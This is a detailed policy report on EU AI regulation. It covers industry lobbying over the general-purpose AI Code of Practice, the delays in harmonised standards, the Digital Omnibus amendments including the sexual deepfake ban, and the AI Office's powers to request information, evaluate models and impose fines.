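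Industry practice also affects how strict the code will be in future. Its glossary defines "best practice" as the methods that providers of these models accept as best, and "state of the art" as research and technology that goes beyond that. The standard therefore rises for everyone if the leading developers improve their tests, but if they all neglect the same problem, the AI Office will have to rely on outside research to show that better methods exist.

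The code fixes more in advance than a voluntary policy does. Signatories must always cover four compulsory risks, whereas a company can remove any risk from its own policy at any time. Signatories must also bring in outside evaluators, show their results to a public authority and report incidents by set deadlines. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter a minimum standard that may shape expectations of developers worldwide. Developers still choose what level of risk is acceptable, as they did under the voluntary policies, but they must now justify that choice to the AI Office.

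### What companies asked for

Companies took their objections to national governments as well as the chairs, because member states had to assess the finished code through the AI Board. The German parliament's lobby register contains some of the papers they sent. Google's two-page *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* criticised the second draft. Google's German subsidiary sent the paper to the finance ministry on 17 February 2025, according to the Bundestag's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025).

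The economics ministry received two more papers, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* on 10 February and *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* on 8 April, according to the Bundestag (2025). Microsoft very probably wrote both. Its German subsidiary updated its own entry on 8 April (Bundestag, *Microsoft Deutschland GmbH*, 2025). The February paper also shares phrases about copyright with Google and Microsoft lobby papers quoted in *Coded for Privileged Access*, Corporate Europe Observatory's investigation with LobbyControl.

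Both companies complained that the second draft went beyond the Act. Google argued that the performance indicators created perverse incentives. Microsoft objected to a requirement to devote a specific percentage of engineering hours to risk work because it thought this would discourage automation. The final chapter includes neither the indicators nor the percentage.

Not all companies took the same position. Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open models, wrote comments titled *EU AI Act* that praised the third draft for making release decisions more transparent.

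### External evaluation before release

The second draft would have required providers to give external evaluators time, engineering support, a computing budget and "non-restrictive" access to a model on request. Google replied that compulsory third-party assessments could expose its intellectual property and create bottlenecks. Microsoft preferred looser arrangements after release, such as external research and bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report flaws).

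Researchers outside the companies wanted a firm requirement for external assessment. The European technology policy think tank interface (2025) argued that stringent third-party assessments were vital to the integrity of the safety process. The third draft made it harder for providers to exempt themselves from external assessment. The Ada Lovelace Institute welcomed this, but thought the draft's safeguards as a whole were "considerably diluted" from the first draft.

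In April Microsoft asked the drafters to make external assessment optional. It pointed out that recital 114 of the Act allows either internal or external testing, and that there were few qualified assessors. Under its proposal, the code would have encouraged external assessment only if the model posed additional risks and the provider lacked the expertise to assess them itself but could find a qualified assessor.

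The chairs kept the requirement in the final chapter, under which independent evaluators must test a model before release unless it is a similarly safe or safer model or the provider could not appoint a qualified evaluator. To use the second exception, the provider must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. After release, the provider must give independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards.

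The exceptions resemble two of Microsoft's conditions. The chairs left out the other condition, a lack of in-house expertise, which would have made the biggest difference because a company the size of Google or Microsoft could almost always claim to have enough expertise. But the exception for a failed search could still excuse many providers because, as *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) notes, there are few qualified evaluators.

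### The list of risks

The first draft listed six systemic risks. The second divided the list into systemic risks, which providers had to assess, and "additional risks for consideration", which were optional. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to become optional, and the third draft made that change. Under that draft, providers would have had to deal with discrimination only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities.

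The identical wording is good evidence that the two companies coordinated, but weaker evidence that they caused the change, because the drafters gave their own reason for it. According to Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, the drafters argued that the developer of a general-purpose model cannot know all its uses, so the companies that build on it should be responsible for applications that infringe human rights. Google and Microsoft had made a very similar argument during the negotiations on the Act, so it is hard to separate the drafters' reason from the companies' influence.

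Civil society organisations wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, to object to making measures on fundamental rights, privacy and child sexual abuse material voluntary. Eight current and former MEPs also wrote to her, expressing "great concern". Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for press freedom, walked out of the process.

The final list is a compromise. Discrimination is not one of the four compulsory risks, but signatories must consider it when they look for others. Torchio and Goodger welcome the end of the two-tier list but ask for a future version to give discrimination a clearer place. Part of the old hierarchy remains, because a provider can never rule out the four compulsory risks but can decide that discrimination isn't specific to the most advanced models. This would not be hard to argue, since much weaker models also discriminate.

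The drafters kept harmful manipulation in the list's compulsory group, although Microsoft had asked them in April to move it out. Microsoft argued that manipulation depends mainly on how a company builds a model into a product and that the Act already bans manipulative techniques.

### What the AI Office and the public can see

The third draft would have required providers to submit a separate report four weeks after notifying the Commission about a model. In it, they would have forecast the model's capabilities and described its potential risks and planned safeguards, in most cases before training had finished. The Ada Lovelace Institute welcomed the draft's provision for sharing information before release and wanted it to be more robust. Microsoft argued that such a report would be premature and misleading, and asked the drafters to delete the measure and move any useful parts into the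 framework and the model report.

The final code omits the separate report. Of the late changes, this one most closely follows a known company request. The AI Office still receives a company's framework early, but it may not see a full account of a model until the day of release. Torchio and Goodger consider this dangerous because officials may learn about a new capability too late to act. They want companies to share interim reports before release.

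Google had argued that the second draft's public disclosure requirements were excessive and would create security risks. In the final version, signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. This wording lets the provider judge, at least at first, whether publication is necessary. Signatories can also remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. Torchio and Goodger count public transparency among the requirements that survived, though rights holders and civil society groups judged the text as a whole less favourably.

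The drafters also removed a commitment to protect whistleblowers. The code still lists not retaliating against people who report systemic risks to the authorities as one possible sign of a "healthy risk culture". The short papers from Google and Microsoft do not mention whistleblowers, so there is no direct evidence that either company asked for this change, although Google also sent the German government a 102-page submission. The chairs described the existing legal protections as limited and recommended that the AI Office set up its own channel for whistleblowers.

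### Transparency and copyright

The other two chapters can apply to any provider of a general-purpose model. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani) sets out three measures for providers, which are to document each model on a standard form, pass on the relevant information, and keep the records accurate and secure.

The copyright chapter covers the copyright policy that the Act already requires. Companies resisted this part of the code more than any other, according to a participant from a non-profit quoted by Corporate Europe Observatory. BusinessEurope, a federation of employers, called it the "make or break" chapter.

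The second draft would have required providers to check datasets that they obtained from others. In February Google asked for this requirement to be limited to "reasonable efforts", and the third draft, published a month later, used that exact phrase. The phrase is standard legal language, but the timing is consistent with Google having influenced the draft. Writers wanted much more, including a list of the individual works used in training. Nina George of the European Writers' Council said that without one, writers could neither file complaints nor check whether companies had respected their refusals to let their work be used.

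The final text strengthened some of the wording. Freshfields, a law firm, found that binding commitments had replaced "best efforts" and that the chapter set a significantly higher standard for compliance. Torchio and Goodger are less impressed, noting that the main measures cover only material collected by web crawlers, the programs that copy pages automatically, and not data from other sources, such as users' posts on a company's own platform. Authors also did not get the title-by-title list they wanted.

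### The dispute over privileged access

Google told the Commission in January 2025 that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl concluded the opposite in their April report, which drew on interviews with participants and on leaked lobby papers.

They complained mainly about the workshops for model providers. Nearly half of those invited were American companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. About 350 other organisations had no access and, according to the two groups' sources, never received the promised minutes. In the larger meetings, participants could not speak or write comments. They submitted questions in advance and voted on them, and officials normally considered the ten most popular. Civil society organisations got their own workshop only after the third draft. One participant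 said the organisers told them then that only minor changes were still possible.

Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a think tank, described the arrangement as a possible compromise, since the Act had not required the Commission to include civil society. There was also a practical reason to hold the workshops, because developers know best whether a test is feasible, but this does not explain why other participants could not read the minutes.

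The criticism grew as the deadline approached. In June, Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading American companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Nemitz knew the Commission well, having recently retired as a senior official there, but he and Oueslati were arguing for a stricter code. Torchio and Goodger report that experts in the working groups also found the process markedly less transparent from around the third draft, but conclude that the Commission mostly managed it skilfully.

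A second complaint concerned Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies, the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024, Intellera belonged to Accenture, which works with several model providers, and the Centre had large technology companies among its paying members. According to insiders, the consultants organised meetings and summarised written comments for the drafters. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the two groups that such ties were not illegal and did not automatically amount to a conflict of interest, but could be a political problem. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the groups took the matter in June 2025 to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

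The Commission did not answer the groups' questions before they published their report, and in June the groups said it had still not responded to their criticism, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). The Commission had disclosed the workshops, however, when it announced the third draft. It said that it would offer dedicated sessions to model providers and national representatives, and that the chairs planned others for civil society and for companies that build on models. The safety chairs did not address the accusation directly in their July statement. They described the chapter as the product of feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts, and said that it had involved "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints.

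The groups make a strong case that access was unequal. It is less certain how much this affected the code, because the best-connected companies still failed to make external evaluation optional or to remove harmful manipulation from the list. Pressure also came from the American government, whose mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the code, according to Euronews (2025).

### Who signed and who refused

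Because signing was voluntary, companies could bargain by threatening to refuse. A civil society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that a code without signatures would be "a joke", and that the drafters therefore wanted to give providers "enough to get them to sign". Nemitz and Oueslati argued that the Commission was underestimating its position, since it could adopt the code without the companies' consent and the Act would bind them anyway.

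Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote in July 2025 that the code created "legal uncertainties" and that its measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. The second objection has some basis, since the Act itself does not require external testing. But Meta had already said in February, five months before the final text existed, that it would not sign. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that Meta's refusal at that stage depended on whether the drafters made significant changes. They made some, but Meta still did not sign.

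Google signed the code despite its objections. It said on 30 July that the final version came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals, according to Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice*. Bloomberg Law's *Google to Sign EU AI Code, Warns of Competitiveness Risks* (2025) reports that Google remained worried about copyright, the exposure of trade secrets and slower approvals. The German trade association Bitkom (2025) found the code simpler and closer to the law than the early drafts, but still thought the testing duties too vague.

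Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. The company said it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the code harmful to innovation and the copyright provisions an overreach.

In September 2026 the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral AI. The other 14 are Aleph Alpha, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Almawave, Domyn, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. Many of these 14 are small firms for which only the transparency and copyright chapters are likely to matter. Two of the signatories, Aleph Alpha and Mistral, had lobbied in 2023 against binding rules for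 models.

Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told the IAPP that model providers had "obtained important concessions" and so had no excuse for not upholding the code. Besides Meta, the companies that have not signed include Apple, which the Commission had invited to the provider workshops, and the large Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Companies that do not sign can expect more requests for information from the AI Office.

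## Technical standards and the delay of the EU's high-risk rules

The Code of Practice covers general-purpose models. For high-risk AI systems, such as hiring tools, the AI Act relies on harmonised standards instead. The Commission wanted these standards in 2025 because most high-risk duties were to start in August 2026 under the original Act. The standards bodies missed the 2025 date, and the lack of standards became the main argument for postponing the duties.

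### From a legal duty to a test

The Act describes most high-risk duties in general terms. Article 9, for example, requires a provider to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights until the remaining risk is "acceptable", but it does not set an acceptable level. In May 2023, while lawmakers were still negotiating the Act, the European Commission asked two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards that supply these details. The Commission lists ten subjects: risk management, data quality, record keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

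The Act requires a company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, to check its training data for bias. A standard could specify which groups of applicants to compare, how to measure the difference in error rates between them, and what to do if the difference is large. The company's engineers could then run the test, and an inspector could repeat it. If there were no standard, the company would have to choose its own method without knowing whether the authorities would accept it.

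A draft standard goes through several stages before it has legal effect. Experts write it in working groups, and national standards bodies and outside organisations comment on it during a public enquiry. After CEN and CENELEC publish the finished version, the European Commission checks it against the Act, using a checklist that covers, for instance, whether the tests are reproducible and whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices. If the standard passes, its reference is published in the Official Journal. From then on, an authority that doubts a product that follows the standard has to show that the product does not comply. Most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance, so the standard may be the most detailed test that anyone applies before sale.

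European standards have long covered the safety of products such as toys and medical devices. Researchers cited in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) say the AI Act is the first EU law to use them for fundamental rights. A laboratory can measure how easily a toy catches fire, but there is no agreed limit on how differently a hiring tool may treat men and women. According to *Standardised bias?*, an academic commentary, standards bodies arguably lack the legitimacy to settle such questions themselves, but they may be unable to reach a consensus among groups with conflicting interests.

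Standards writers often avoid the problem by prescribing a process instead of a result, so a company could follow every step in a standard and still sell a tool that discriminates. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired the committee that writes the AI standards, told Corporate Europe Observatory that this approach "tends to make enforcement of an outcome harder".

### Who writes the standards

CEN and CENELEC set up their joint technical committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. Experts join through a member country's standards body, but in the working groups they speak for themselves or their employers and seek consensus. National delegations make the strategic decisions and vote on drafts. Britain's standards body, BSI, takes part despite Brexit.

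The two organisations publish no list of members, and under their code of conduct, participants must not reveal who else attends. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn and other public pages, and in January 2025 reported finding 143 people involved in the committee. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies (together 55%). Another 23 came from universities and think tanks (16%) and 13 from civil society (9%). Nearly a quarter of the company representatives worked for American corporations. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on the committee, while most European companies had one.

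The Commission says that more than 200 experts take part, so the sample is incomplete. Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to think the sample is biased, but consultants looking for clients may be more likely than trade unionists to mention the committee on LinkedIn.

The Commission has given two different accounts of the committee's makeup. In January 2025 it told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority. It later replied to the European Ombudsman, who had opened an inquiry after the group complained. In that reply, the Commission cited a survey, begun by the committee in March 2025, in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. The Commission does not say how many people answered. The categories may also explain part of the gap between the survey and Corporate Europe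 Observatory's figures, because a self-employed consultant could count as independent in the first but as industry in the second.

Even an accurate headcount would be a poor measure of influence. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty of its members follow the work and at most five write the standards. People with a salary and a travel budget for this work are more likely to be among those who write.

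There is a good case for letting company experts help write the standards. The Commission argues that turning legal requirements into specifications takes highly technical people, and that companies are the main users of the standards. An engineer who has built a logging system knows which records it can keep and how much keeping them costs. If only regulators and campaigners wrote the standards, they might well prescribe tests that nobody could run.

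This argument does less to justify giving the same few companies several voices. A multinational with offices in several countries can join the standards body in each of them. One expert described hearing people from seven countries express similar opinions and later learning that "they all have the same line manager". Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations, though a head of delegation must present the position agreed at home. Companies also make up more than half of the French, British and Dutch committees that decide those positions, and only two of the British committee's 89 members come from civil society.

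Organisations without a commercial interest have less money and fewer votes. EU law gives four bodies, representing small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions, a right to take part, but they cannot vote. On average, the EU pays the consumer body €1.37 million a year and the trade union confederation €366,000 for all their work on standards, of which AI is a small part. The Commission says the grants mostly offset the costs, but accepts that these organisations still struggle with long procedures, a lack of specialised skills and the need to follow the work in many countries at once. An expert from another non-profit said it took nine months just to get access to the documents.

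These groups do have some influence. The small-business body leads the working group on risk and quality management, and the trade union confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness. Civil society experts told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were improving the protection of fundamental rights in the drafts.

### The dispute over an international standard

The best-documented company request in JTC 21 concerns ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Under agreements with the international standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC give priority to international standards that meet European requirements. Global companies like this arrangement because they can follow one standard everywhere. According to an expert who worked on both committees, American technology companies pushed hard for ISO/IEC 42001 to become the AI Act's standard on quality management.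 A Microsoft employee had edited the international text and was also JTC 21's editor for quality management.

The Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable, against the companies' wishes. In that standard, risk means risk to the organisation, whereas the Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. The expert feared that under the international definition a company could weigh harm to people against its own profits. JTC 21 went through the standard line by line and kept only what fitted the Act.

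The argument delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. Some people interviewed by Corporate Europe Observatory suspected that large companies wanted such delays to keep the work at the international level. They offered no document to support this, and the delays had other causes. In February 2025 the Commission reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their structure and how they fitted together. The quality management standard was still the first to be finished, so the dispute cannot explain why the others took even longer.

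### One finished standard

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the development of standards. If a draft does well in the public enquiry, they can now skip the formal vote that normally follows, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They will deal with any comments from the enquiry in the next version. They call this an exceptional and temporary measure. If an organisation finds a mistake during the enquiry, companies may therefore use the uncorrected text until a revision appears.

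On 30 July 2026, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard written to support the Act. EN 18286 sets out how a provider should organise responsibilities, documents and checks over the lifetime of a high-risk system, and corresponds to the quality management duties in Article 17. It covers one of the ten subjects in the Commission's request. The standards on risk management, cybersecurity and record keeping were still to come.

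Publication alone does not create a presumption of compliance, because the Commission must first complete its review. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, counts 18 JTC 21 documents published and 35 under development. That count can be misleading, because the 18 include a technical report on environmentally sustainable AI and a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists, neither of which would help the maker of a hiring tool show that it complies with the Act.

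### From "stop the clock" to a new law

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, published an open letter asking the Commission to "stop the clock" on the Act for two years. The pause would have covered both the high-risk rules and the duties for general-purpose models, which were due to begin that August. The Commission publicly refused, and the duties began on schedule.

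By the autumn the Commission had softened its position on the high-risk rules. It was collecting evidence for a package to simplify the EU's digital laws, and it told the Ombudsman that it was concerned about the late standards and was considering alternatives. On 19 November it proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) gave several reasons for a delay: harmonised standards and official guidance were missing, and governments had been slow to name the authorities that would enforce the rules and the bodies that would assess products. The Commission estimated that the whole proposal would save businesses and public administrations between €297 million and €433 million. It did not carry out an impact assessment, on the grounds that the changes were technical and left no policy options to compare.

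The missing standards were a problem, but they did not force the EU to postpone the law. Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" when standards are late or inadequate. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning to do so, although it might issue guidance. Companies were right that they lacked instructions, but JTC 21 was only partly to blame, because the Commission was also responsible for some of the missing guidance.

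Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March 2026. Negotiators expected a deal in late April but could not agree on how the Act should apply to products already covered by their own safety laws, according to Mondaq (2026). They reached a deal on 7 May after nine hours of talks in the third trilogue, as reported in Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules*. Critics saw Europe giving in to large technology companies, according to Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026).

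The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records its final vote on 16 June, and the Council followed on 29 June, according to Digital Policy Alert. The law entered into force on 27 July, six days before most high-risk duties would have begun. The approaching start date put pressure on opponents of parts of the package, because if the talks had failed, companies would have faced the original rules with almost no standards to follow.

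### What Parliament and the Council changed

The final text of the European Union's amending law differs from the Commission's proposal in several places:

| Subject | Commission proposal, November 2025 | Final law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the high-risk duties | Depends on when standards or other support tools are available | Fixed dates: 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act, 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
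| Public registration of systems in sensitive areas that the provider considers not to be high-risk | Abolish | Keep, with less information to enter |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Move the duty from companies to the Commission and governments | Keep a duty on companies, but require no specific level of knowledge |
| Sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, for finding and correcting bias | Allow for all AI systems and models, with safeguards | Allow if "strictly necessary", with safeguards |
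| Concessions for small companies | Extend to somewhat larger firms | Extend to somewhat larger firms |
| AI in machinery | No change to the machinery law | Regulate mainly through the machinery law |
| Sexual deepfake tools | No ban | Ban from 2 December 2026 |

The new dates postpone the rules by 16 months for the listed uses, such as hiring, and by a year for products. The effect will last much longer for some systems, because the Act generally exempts those already on the market when its high-risk duties begin, unless the company later makes significant changes to the design. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 and never redesigns it can keep selling it after the deadline without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The original Act had a similar exemption, but the postponement gives companies another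 16 months to qualify for it.

Fixed dates also removed an incentive to delay the standards. Under the Commission's proposal, the employers of some JTC 21 experts would have had more time to comply if the committee worked slowly, although the Commission could have ended the wait by providing other support tools. Under the final law, the duties begin on the set dates whether or not the standards are ready, so companies now have a reason to want the standards early. The main risk is that Parliament and the Council will postpone the dates again.

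Under the machinery provision, the Commission must add equivalent safety requirements for AI to the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. For other products, such as medical devices, the Commission can lift individual duties in the AI Act if the product's own safety law gives at least the same protection. The new law also narrows the definition of a safety component to exclude features that only make a product more convenient or efficient, unless their failure would endanger somebody.

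The amending law did not postpone the duties of providers of general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirmed that the AI Office could enforce these duties from 2 August 2026, as planned. However, the amending law removed the Commission's power to give a code of practice general validity across the EU by approving it through a formal act, so the Code for general-purpose models can no longer become binding in that way.

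The new law gave some companies a shorter delay. From August 2026 the Act requires providers of generative AI to put machine-readable marks on the images, sound, video and text their systems produce, but providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

### The ban on sexual deepfake tools

The ban was not in the Commission's proposal. Agence Europe reports that it followed the scandal over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which had produced digitally undressed images of women and children.

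The new law prohibits AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or sound to show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexual activity, without explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the law if it sells a system for this purpose. It also does so if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from its system without significant technical changes, and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent this and correct misuse. The developer of an ordinary image generator must therefore build and maintain effective filters, but does not automatically break the law when one user gets past them. A person or organisation that uses a system breaks the law only if they use it to make such material.

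This is a new restriction in a law that otherwise mostly gives companies more time or less paperwork. Lawmakers added it within months, without waiting for a standard.

### Comparing the proposals with company requests

The January 2026 study by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl matches three of the Commission's proposals on the AI Act with industry requests. The requests come from company replies to a Commission consultation that ran from 16 September to 14 October 2025, five to nine weeks before the proposal. Officials could therefore have used them, but the two groups quote only a handful of the 513 replies the Commission received.

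The Act lets a provider decide that its system is not high-risk even if the system is used in a sensitive area, for example because it only does preparatory work. The provider must then register it in a public database. DigitalEurope, a trade association, asked the EU to abolish registration altogether. Dot Europe, another association, asked only that providers who could justify such a decision should not have to register. The Commission proposed almost exactly what Dot Europe had requested.

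The two groups exaggerated when they wrote that the change would remove any possibility of public oversight, because the Act separately requires providers to document their reasons and give them to the authorities on request. But the public, including people assessed by such a system, would have lost a way of learning that it existed. Parliament and the Council kept the database and shortened the form. The trade associations seem to have persuaded the Commission on this point, or at least agreed with it, but they did not get the law they wanted.

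CCIA and DigitalEurope wanted a delay until at least 12 months after the relevant standards or guidance became available. Meta asked the EU to pause the implementation and enforcement of the whole Act while it made "meaningful reforms". The Commission's proposal resembled the associations' request, since it tied the dates to standards and other support. However, the Commission had identified problems with the drafts in February 2025, and European companies had asked for a pause in July, so it had reason to consider a delay before the autumn replies. The final law dropped the link to standards, so companies could end up with less than the 12 months they wanted if the remaining standards are late. The duties for general-purpose models stayed in force, so Meta did not get a pause of the whole Act.

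The original Act allowed providers of high-risk systems, under strict conditions, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity and health in order to find and correct bias. Google asked the Commission to extend this permission to "all AI systems and general purpose AI models". The Information Technology Industry Council, an American trade association, asked for much the same. The Commission proposed the extension, and Parliament and the Council accepted it in substance.

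This is the best evidence of influence among the three, because the request was specific and became law. But the change also had a justification unrelated to helping Google. A company can hardly check whether its software treats ethnic groups differently if it does not know anyone's ethnicity, and software outside the high-risk category can discriminate too. The two groups argue that technical corrections for bias often fail and that companies will use the permission to collect more training data. The final law limits that risk by allowing a company to use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic data, would be inadequate. The company may not share the sensitive data and must delete it after correcting the bias.

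Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl show that the proposal was close to what the industry wanted in all three areas. They published their comparison six months before the final law and did not aim to measure how often companies failed to get what they wanted. Of the three changes, only the one on sensitive data passed in roughly the form companies had requested. The final law included the delay but did not link it to standards, and it kept the registration requirement.

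A Commission spokesperson said in The Brussels Times' *US tech giants allying with European far-right to strip back EU rules* that the Commission "firmly rejects" the allegations, and that civil society, small companies and universities had had the same opportunity to contribute. All of them could reply to the consultation, but the Commission also held many bilateral meetings, to which they did not necessarily have equal access. CCIA Europe told the newspaper that it supported efforts to simplify the EU's technology rules and did not comment on its members' strategies. Meta did not respond to the newspaper. Google, Meta and Microsoft also did not respond to an invitation to comment from the Business and Human Rights Centre, a non-profit that asks companies to reply to such criticism.

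### Pressure from Washington and from manufacturers

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also say that the Trump administration backed a year-long campaign to delay the Act. The Brussels Times reports that Trump had threatened the EU with tariffs for regulating American technology companies, so European officials had a reason to avoid a confrontation. But a general threat does not explain why the EU chose these particular changes. The American government had opposed the Code of Practice, and the best-known American AI companies provide general-purpose models. If American pressure had been decisive, the rules for these models would have been the obvious ones to postpone, but they went ahead on time.

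The changes fit the interests of European manufacturers better. Makers of industrial equipment often have to comply with a product-safety law as well as the AI Act, and they benefit from the later date for products, the narrower definition of a safety component and the transfer of machinery to its own law. The Commission's proposal would have amended only the AI Act and an aviation law, so the transfer of machinery must have come from Parliament or the Council. The dispute over regulated products also delayed the agreement. Manufacturers had asked for a pause in a public letter in July 2025, but the letter did not ask for the machinery transfer. Without dated requests from manufacturers to governments or MEPs, their influence on the machinery provision is plausible but unproven.

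The Commission also had its own political programme to simplify EU law. It had proposed ten simplification packages since February 2025, according to the Council's announcement of its final vote. The packages covered subjects including agriculture, defence and chemicals, so technology companies cannot have been the only reason for the programme. But the companies knew that the Commission was looking for rules to cut, and the consultation gave them a chance to suggest some.

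## Enforcement by the EU's AI Office since August 2026

Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models began on schedule despite the Digital Omnibus. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to investigate and fine providers. Over the next four months, the AI Office sent formal requests for information to more than 30 companies. By early December, no formal model evaluations, orders to companies or fines had been made public.

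### Requests, evaluations and orders

The Commission normally starts by asking for documents. According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, it can request the records the Act requires a provider to keep, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. It does not need to suspect a breach. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. If a company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request and fine the company for ignoring it, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

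If a provider's answers are not enough to judge compliance, the AI Office can evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board of national representatives. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows the office to evaluate one of the most capable models to investigate its systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, the office's group of independent advisers. For these evaluations, the office does not have to show that the provider's answers were inadequate.

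The Act mentions access through an API (an interface that lets other software send queries to a model) and access to source code. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the detailed procedure, evaluators may also get access to the model's weights and the infrastructure it runs on, as well as any access that the provider gives its own employees. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logs of what the evaluators do, because the provider could otherwise learn which tests they were running.

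The Commission can have independent experts carry out the evaluation. It can appoint members of the scientific panel directly or choose other experts through an open call. It must consider any contracts the experts have had with AI providers in at least the previous 12 months. A provider can object in writing that an expert is not independent or not qualified, but it cannot veto the appointment.

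The Commission can next order a provider to take measures. The Act calls this a request, but the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. The European Commission's *Article 93* lets it tell a provider to comply with its documentation, copyright and representation duties where this is "necessary and appropriate". Before ordering measures against a systemic risk, it must evaluate the model and find "serious and substantiated concern". It can also restrict a model's availability, withdraw the model from the market or recall it, though a recall would achieve little if thousands of people had already downloaded the weights. The article sets no separate test for these last three steps, which are the most drastic.

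A provider may be able to avoid an order by offering commitments to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission can make these binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition cases, in which companies often offer remedies to end an investigation without a finding that they broke the law.

In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings for a fine. It can do this if the model threatens serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the provider appears to have broken the Act.

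### The right to be heard and the size of a fine

The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before an evaluation or an order, but the Act does not require it to. A recital included in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* also gives providers the procedural rights in a 2019 EU law on product inspections. That law normally allows a company at least ten working days to comment before an authority acts.

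Providers have stronger rights before a fine. The Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. On request, the provider can see the documents the findings mention, with business secrets removed. It can also challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines for breaking the Act's rules, failing to answer a request or giving misleading information, denying access for an evaluation, and disobeying an order. The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher:

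| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million |
| €40 billion | €1.2 billion | €1.2 billion |

The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the fixed amount applies, so the smaller company in the table could in theory be fined 7.5% of its turnover, although the Commission must keep every fine proportionate. Christoph notes that the EU's maximum fines are higher under its data protection law (4%) and its law on online platforms (6%).

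The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Requests for information and other steps in an investigation restart that period, but the total cannot exceed ten years plus any time the case spends in court.

### Older models, signatories and the scientific panel

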